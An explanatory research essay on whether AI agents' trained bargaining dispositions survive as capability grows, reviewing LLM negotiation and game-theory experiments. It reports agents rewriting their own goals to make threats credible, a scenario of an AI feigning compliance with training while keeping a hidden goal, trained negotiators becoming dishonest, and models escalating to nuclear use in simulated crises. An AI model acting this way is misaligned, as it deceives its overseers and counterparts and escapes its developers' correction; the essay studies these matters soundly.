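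Real agents' dispositions would probably be partly observable. In the sales example, overconfidence survives if agents observe it with limited error, or can't observe it in some encounters. AI agents might be easier to read than people. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes one way this could happen, in which agents submit their code to a program that reports their goals and keeps everything else secret. Even an agent that discloses nothing about itself reveals some of its preferences through its actions.

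The visibility of an agent's dispositions also matters when a developer makes it less spiteful, because counterparts that notice the change might offer it worse terms. Macé and colleagues expect this disadvantage to be fairly small, because other agents may not know what shaped the agent's preferences or may have already committed to their own demands. If they are right, a visibly spiteful agent wouldn't gain much from its spite either.

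### Agents that alter their own goals

A highly capable agent might change the bargaining disposition its developer gave it. Miller and colleagues argue that an AGI would sometimes want to rewrite its own utility function so that others believed its promises and threats. This usually requires that the change serves the agent's current goals, that the agent cares how other agents treat it, and that those agents can at least partly observe the change.

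In one example, two agents have $100 to divide and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that rewrote itself to find anything below $80 unbearable would probably get $80. If both agents did this, they would get nothing.

Developers might then have much less influence over bargaining, since an agent could replace whatever disposition it started with. The size of this loss depends on how much competition the agent faces. An AGI far more powerful than everything around it has no need to influence others and would keep its original goals. With a few strong rivals, it would probably make some changes. Miller and colleagues also imagine an extreme environment in which many AGIs have the same technology and any that falls slightly behind its peers dies. If they failed to agree on limits to the competition, each would have to give up more and more of its original goals to influence the others,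 until the survivors all had nearly the same utility function.

In that environment, training would make almost no difference in the long run. But this requires all of those conditions together, and a world with a few large AI developers and some law enforcement doesn't meet them. Where competition is milder, an agent judges each possible change to itself by the goals it already has, so its training still influences what it becomes.

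A series of such changes can lead to an outcome the agent would never have chosen. In another of their examples, an AGI that wants only paperclips allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks, and each rewrites itself to value both equally. A third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless the allies adopt its goals. The allies' new values favour agreeing, so the original paperclip maximiser ends up opposed to paperclips. It could have prevented this by also making itself unwilling to accept later changes that its original goals would have ruled out.

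### Which dispositions would survive reflection

Suppose an agent can examine its own dispositions and change any it considers mistaken. Whether it keeps a trained habit then depends on the kind of habit.

If A opens every negotiation by demanding 0.55 only because this worked in training, the habit is a heuristic for getting something else A wants. A will no longer need it once it can calculate the best opening for each counterpart. Those who expect bargaining dispositions to disappear among capable agents are probably right about dispositions of this kind.

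Spite is different if it is a final preference, something the agent wants for its own sake. Suppose A has an s of 0.5 and is considering whether to remove its spite. Without it, A would accept a share of 0.42. By A's current preferences, that outcome is worth 0.42 − 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.13, while a fight is worth 0.2. A therefore has no reason to make the change, however well it reasons.

A might still agree to give up its spite in exchange for something. If A and B both have an s of 0.5, a fight leaves both worse off by their own standards, and they could both gain by giving up their spite together. If both have an s of 1, no such exchange can benefit both, so they have no reason to agree to one.

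Reflection also tends to leave priors unchanged. An agent that thinks 80 per cent of its counterparts will concede regards this as a fact about the world. New evidence will change its mind, but thinking harder about the same evidence may not.

Fairness standards are harder to classify, because an agent trained to insist on equal shares may care about equality itself or may have learned that equal demands usually succeed. In a population where everyone splits equally, both kinds of agent behave the same way, and neither has a reason to stop. They behave differently when they meet a counterpart that follows another norm. The agent that cares about equality keeps insisting on it and fights, even when this leaves it worse off, while the other drops the standard once equal demands stop succeeding and looks for the best terms available.

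Much therefore depends on whether training produces final preferences or only heuristics. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* suggests one reason it might produce preferences. The simplest successful strategy for a single game is a fixed action. An agent that plays many games would need a separate rule for each, and if keeping many rules puts agents at a disadvantage, selection can favour a general preference about how others fare that applies in all of them. An agent trained in a wide variety of negotiations is then more likely to acquire a lasting preference than one trained on a single task. The argument is weaker for agents that can easily store and apply detailed rules, as highly capable ones might.

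Some evidence also suggests that preferences don't fade as models improve. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks that they then had to perform. The more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, many of which, such as one for leisure, the training objectives would not explain. However, an agent with firm preferences about tasks could still be flexible in a negotiation.

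Macé and colleagues focus on spite because agents generally try to preserve their preferences, which makes preferences more stable than other parts of their behaviour. That stability helps a developer only if training can shape the preferences to begin with. In one of their scenarios, an AI starts with a loose collection of motives that earn it reward, and these later develop into a definite goal. By then, the AI understands its training well enough to behave as its developers want while keeping the goal. Spite picked up early could become part of that goal, and later training would have trouble removing it.

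In another scenario, the order of training matters little, and the AI's goals depend only on what the training rewards overall and on what neural networks learn easily. Developers would then have to change the rewards, for instance by reducing the share of training that sets agents against each other. Macé and colleagues don't claim to know which scenario is more realistic, or whether either method would work.

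If developers succeed in making an agent want what its owner wants, spite is less of a concern. Unless its owner was spiteful too, such an agent would regard its own spite as a defect and want it corrected. Macé and colleagues therefore expect measures against spite to matter most where developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended. Priors and fairness standards could still cause conflict, because even an entirely loyal agent can misjudge a counterpart or insist on a norm that its owner shares and the counterpart doesn't.

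### Commitments made before an agent is fully capable

A heuristic can have permanent effects even if the agent would later drop it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If they did this out of a trained habit, before they could reason carefully about it, their more capable successors would fight over demands that neither successor would have chosen.

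Clifton recommends concentrating on this early period. The aim would be to make sure that AIs start out reasoning well enough to avoid locking in a catastrophic commitment or corrupting their later deliberation, rather than to solve the theory of bargaining in advance. One suggestion is a manual for overseers of AIs that share their goals, explaining which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to prevent.

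On this account, caution about binding commitments is a disposition worth training, but it needs to last only until the agent can judge for itself which commitments are wise. In the meantime, the cautious agent is at a disadvantage because a rival that commits first may get the larger share.

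## What experiments with language models show

Language models allow a partial test of whether trained dispositions persist as models become more capable. Developers train them differently, each company offers models of several strengths, and the models can bargain with one another. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, stronger models wasted less of the available gain and accepted fewer bad deals. They did not converge in the same way on how readily to cooperate or how to divide the gains.

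### Do stronger models play closer to equilibrium?

The easiest test is the harmony game, which leaves nothing to negotiate because each player does best by cooperating whatever the other does, and both do best when both cooperate. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated in every round. Other models often failed to cooperate because they reacted to the counterpart's reputation, strategy and displays of emotion, none of which changes the best choice in this game. When the researchers set the reasoning models to think as little as possible, they found one lapse, by Claude 4.6. Reasoning seems to remove this kind of mistake, but the harmony game has only one equilibrium, so it can't show what happens when there are several.

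*When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested models on a harder task, negotiating supply contracts, and compared their results with a calculated equilibrium. The buyer knows whether demand for a product is high or low, while the seller thinks both are equally likely. For up to ten rounds, they take turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and they get nothing if they don't agree. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table gives results for models bargaining with copies of themselves, grouped by how strong each model is compared with others from the same company.

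| | Share of possible gain | Share after deducting for delay | Average rounds | Contracts that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 98.9% | 65.3% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 96.4% | 68.0% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 91.0% | 65.4% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 96.4% | 1.25 | none |

Stronger models agreed on better terms but took longer, whereas negotiators in equilibrium would have settled almost at once. Once losses from delay were deducted, the strongest models did no better than the weakest. The delay would be trivial in an ordinary purchase, because language models exchange offers in seconds, but serious if the agents were sabotaging each other while they talked.

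More capable models also don't reliably use private information as theory predicts. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), each of five models played 320 trials against a copy of itself, haggling over everyday goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller both named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. In some trials, one side knew the worst price the other would accept, while the other knew only a range for its opponent's.

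Standard theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the gain. With all five models, the uninformed side got more.

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller was informed | Seller's share when only the buyer was informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

GPT-5.5 came closer to the prediction than the older GPT-5.2 when the buyer was uninformed, but was further from it when the seller was uninformed. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was no further from the prediction than the large models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side conceded towards the other side's extreme opening price. The informed side also made misleading claims, but gained little from them.

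The experiment shows that the models failed to exploit an advantage, but it doesn't show that they were out of equilibrium. The prediction comes from games with different rules, such as one in which the informed side makes a final offer. When both sides name prices at once, as in the Nash demand game, many prices can be equilibria.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, conclude that better models do not negotiate better. They had four OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, each bargaining with itself 100 times. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay $235,000. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, while the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. The models mostly did not adjust when Shah and colleagues changed which side had better alternatives and more time. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, settled at $235,000 whether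 the seller's position was strong or weak. However, all four models were small, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of greater capability.

Models may also understand a counterpart without using what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could mostly state what the other side wanted, but this knowledge did not reliably guide their concessions. Opening offers and short-term accommodation had more influence. Giving the agents a template for proposing exchanges made their proposals clearer but no more effective. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also rejects the assumption that better general abilities are enough to bring models to equilibrium in negotiations.

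Despite these weaknesses, GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained students on scenarios from a business school's negotiation course in *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026). *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues) reports more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models divided items, negotiated treaties and set budgets together. More capable models increased the total gain but also took more from weaker partners. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably improve their results. Much of the more capable models' advantage came from weaker partners' losses, and two equally capable agents could not both gain this way from each other.

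### When reasoning makes agreement harder

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models from two families. When the models answered immediately, the three larger ones always cooperated, while the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, played close to equilibrium. When they reasoned step by step, the larger models betrayed more often on average, though two of them varied a lot between runs.

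Reasoning also made the models coordinate less often in games like Bach or Stravinsky. When they answered immediately, they coordinated almost every time because one of them gave way. Reasoning first weakened that habit, and one player began to press for its own favourite, but it didn't supply another way to choose. A stronger reasoner might find one, but these results give no reason to assume that it would.

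### Do differences in temperament shrink?

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, over 51,906 trials. The models' coordination scores were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85. They differed far more in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent.

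Strong models differ less than those two do. GPT-5 Nano was one of OpenAI's smallest models, while Opus 4.6 was one of Anthropic's largest. Among larger models, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56 per cent, and Anthropic's four larger models between 69 and 72 per cent. The models also faced different opponents, since Affonso tested most of the larger ones only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, while the smaller ones also played each other.

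The remaining gap is considerable, and newer models did not consistently move in one direction. Google's Flash models went from cooperating 8 per cent of the time to 57 per cent over several generations, while OpenAI's Mini models went from 50 per cent to 6 per cent. A general effect of capability can't easily explain these opposite trends, so differences in training are a more likely cause. But Affonso did not vary the training and so can't identify what changed.

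The models also behaved differently near the end of a game. If players know that a Prisoner's Dilemma will last ten rounds, neither has anything to lose by betraying the other in the last one. Since both will betray in that round whatever happened earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth, and so on back to the first, so in equilibrium they never cooperate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57 per cent of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and in none of the final ones. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated.

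GPT-5 Nano therefore played closest to equilibrium, but it would earn far fewer points this way against a copy of itself than it would by cooperating. In Affonso's version of the game, two players who cooperate each earn 3 points a round, while two who betray each other each earn 1. Playing close to equilibrium doesn't indicate skill here, and a population that reached equilibrium would be in a conflict that lowered every player's score.

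Gemini's behaviour looks like a heuristic that it dropped once cooperation had no future benefit. Affonso is inclined to read Claude's behaviour as something closer to a final preference for cooperation, but acknowledges that Claude may not have reasoned backward from the end. If so, a more capable version might stop cooperating too.

### Conciliatory bargaining and who gains from it

Current models often ask for less than they could get. In Affonso's Nash demand games, average demands in cross-play ranged from 32 to 51 per cent, and models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not generally demand less. Demands at these averages would almost never add up to more than the total, but two agents that each asked for 32 per cent would leave more than a third of it unclaimed. An agent that expected its opponent to ask for 32 per cent would do better to ask for 68. If two agents had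 both learned to do this against earlier opponents, their demands would exceed the total when they met each other.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* shows how a more calculating agent can behave. It compares 216 people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a specially written program in a game where groups of three trade coloured chips. Every player values green chips at 50 cents and has private values for the other colours. The program estimates the other players' values from past trades and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

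In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 per cent of the greatest possible gain and groups of people achieved 59 per cent. Across all versions, the program achieved between 74 and 80 per cent and Gemini between 42 and 45 per cent. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and other copies readily accepted. The program asked for more than it offered and was often refused. It still did better, partly because a refusal only used up a turn. If each refusal had started a fight, the same proposals might have been disastrous.

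The researchers kept people, language models and programs in separate groups, so the program did not succeed by exploiting conciliatory partners. They expect that people might bargain more aggressively if they learned their counterparts were conciliatory models. The models' owners would then have a reason to want harder bargainers, even if the present models cooperate well with one another.

Models from different developers can also divide gains differently while still reaching agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, when a model bargained with itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 for Google's and 70 for Alibaba's. The strongest models always reached a deal in these negotiations. When the strongest models from different companies bargained with each other, Google's got 67 per cent as buyer and 48 per cent as seller, while Alibaba's got 27 per cent as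 seller. In these cases, the choice of developer affected how much each side gained, but the results don't show that it affected the chance of conflict.

### Instructions and temperament

Owners can also change how a model bargains by changing its instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gave each agent a discount factor, which set how patient it was. The discount factors accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the agents' shares that the experiment's design could explain. This is roughly what Rubinstein's model predicts.

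Instructions about negotiating style had less effect in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where some employees told their agents to be friendly and others told them to negotiate hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. Once Anthropic accounted for this, it found no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. The choice of model mattered more. Compared with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

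This experiment is some of the best evidence that an agent's capability can matter more than its disposition. But a sentence in a prompt may change an agent less than training does, and both models came from the same developer. With only 69 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also didn't test how agents behave when failing to reach a deal is dangerous, because an agent that lost one sale could look for another buyer.

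A much larger competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described by its organisers in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), produced contrary evidence. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that the competition included 182,812 negotiations, with instructions written by 286 people, and that prompt strategy was a central influence on results. As Shah and colleagues summarise it, agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often and found more ways for both sides to gain. In that setting, a friendlier manner reduced failed negotiations as well as changing who got what.

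### Models meeting unfamiliar partners

An agent that bargains well with copies of itself may do worse with other agents, as the DORA agents did in Diplomacy. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) tested every pairing of 23 language models, including each with itself, in four games. The games included dividing a dollar and contributing to a common fund. Models cooperated more with partners similar to themselves.

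This finding gives some support to the idea that agents can avoid conflict if they think alike. It doesn't show that greater capability makes agents think alike, because models may be similar for other reasons, such as shared training data. The study also tested cooperation in games without binding commitments, so even dissimilar models had little opportunity to commit themselves irreversibly to conflict.

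### Training models to bargain harder

Comparisons between companies' models can't isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in many ways. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested that effect more directly by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward was the model's own share of the gain from a deal, or nothing if it made no deal.

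When the researchers trained only the buyer, the price fell by about 45 per cent of the available gain. When they trained only the seller, the price rose by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. The method that raised it most pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer was losing money. Training also made the agents less honest, although the researchers had not rewarded dishonesty. Honesty ratings by another model, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.35 for trained buyers and by up to 0.72 for trained sellers.

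The researchers also trained the model to play both roles against itself. After training, it made fewer deals, even though every failed deal earned both sides nothing, and the total gain fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available. In one condition, the seller's share rose by 15 percentage points while the buyer's fell by 22. Here training made the agents more likely to miss a deal that would have left both better off.

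The training method may be partly responsible. It ranked 16 attempts at the same negotiation and rewarded each according to its rank, not the size of its gain. Suppose one demand always earns 0.5, while a bolder one earns 0.6 six times in ten and nothing otherwise. The bolder demand earns 0.36 on average, yet it ranks higher in six comparisons out of ten. Rewarding rank can favour demands that fail too often. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning, and a more capable model might have learned to avoid these losses.

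*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a larger model, with 30 billion parameters. After training, the model earned more than twice the reward of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, even though GPT-5.4 had much greater general ability. Companies that want agents to bargain profitably therefore have a reason to train them specifically for negotiation, and the experiments with Qwen3-8B suggest that careless training of this kind could make conflict more likely.

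### Whether trained behaviour carries over

Training an agent to be conciliatory helps only if it stays conciliatory in disputes unlike those in its training. Within bargaining, trained behaviour often carries over. The 30-billion-parameter negotiator kept its advantage against hostile counterparts and against stronger ones it had not trained with. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained their buyer only in cases where the seller lacked information, but its share rose in all four information conditions, by about 10 to 37 percentage points. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, strong models got similar shares of the gain on cheap and expensive items, while weaker ones did better only on expensive items.

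Behaviour carries over less reliably the more the situation changes. The larger models that always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma did so because of how the researchers presented the game, not because of its payoffs. A developer could see perfect cooperation in a test and then different behaviour when the same incentives are presented in another form.

Deadlines can have a similar effect. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choice. The possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

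Claude won every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of the games with one. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three quarters of those with one. One model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose, so tests without deadlines would have been misleading about its disposition.

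None of the models ever chose to accommodate or withdraw, even under severe pressure, although they sometimes reduced the violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Conflict tended to escalate faster when both sides were highly credible, which fits Clifton's warning that greater credibility can lead agents to carry out more threats.

Each of Payne's comparisons rests on only a few games, and the scenarios gave one leader a reputation for taking risks. Every game also had a winner, so the models may have focused on winning the crisis instead of avoiding a disaster. These results are a reason to test models under many conditions, but they are poor evidence of how often an agent with real weapons would escalate.

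### What a more telling test would vary

In the buying and selling experiments, agents that failed to agree usually got nothing, and they could keep conceding until the last round. Agreement is fairly easy under those rules, and each model in *Used Car Salesbots?* reached a deal in at least 97 per cent of trials in every condition. To study destructive conflict, researchers would need to let agents bind themselves to demands and lose something valuable if those demands clashed. They could then vary how much a clash destroyed, since capable agents should be more cautious when a clash would destroy more.

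Prompts also tended to explain the game and its payoffs. Models have probably learned about the Prisoner's Dilemma in training, and might recognise it even when an experiment gives the options neutral labels. In a real dispute, an agent would have to work out what the other side could do and how much each outcome was worth. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by placing the same conflict inside a long task, such as managing a shared computing budget, without describing it as a game.

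The most useful experiment would start with one model and train several versions that differed only in bargaining disposition, such as one that insists on equal shares, one that follows Nash's bargaining solution, and one that concedes readily. Researchers would pair the versions with one another, then repeat the experiment with increasingly capable models. If capability makes dispositions irrelevant, pairs with different dispositions should eventually clash no more often than pairs with the same one. If they still clash more often among very capable models, training still matters.

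Researchers would also have to separate rational clashes from mistakes. One way is to ask each agent beforehand what it expects its counterpart to demand. A demand that led to a clash was a mistake only if it was a poor choice given those expectations. This test works only if agents report their real expectations and act on them, which *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* gives some reason to doubt. Some of the mistakes in these bargaining experiments may already have disappeared, because the newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest available.

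Such an experiment would need many trials, because the clashes that matter may be rare. If training reduced the rate of clashes from 6 per cent to 2 per cent, researchers would need about 370 negotiations with each version of the model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. With 80 negotiations for each, a typical number for one condition in *Used Car Salesbots?*, they would usually miss it.

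Researchers could also let agents revise their own instructions between disputes, which would help show whether a disposition was a heuristic or a final preference. They could run the same test with and without telling agents how their counterparts had been trained, to measure the effect of that knowledge.

It would also help to know which bargaining dispositions owners would choose for their agents. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues had language models divide items that each side valued differently. They then treated the choice of model as a move in a larger game and looked for that game's equilibria. Using this method on versions of a model with different trained dispositions could show whether owners would stop using stubborn agents or keep choosing them because other agents give way.
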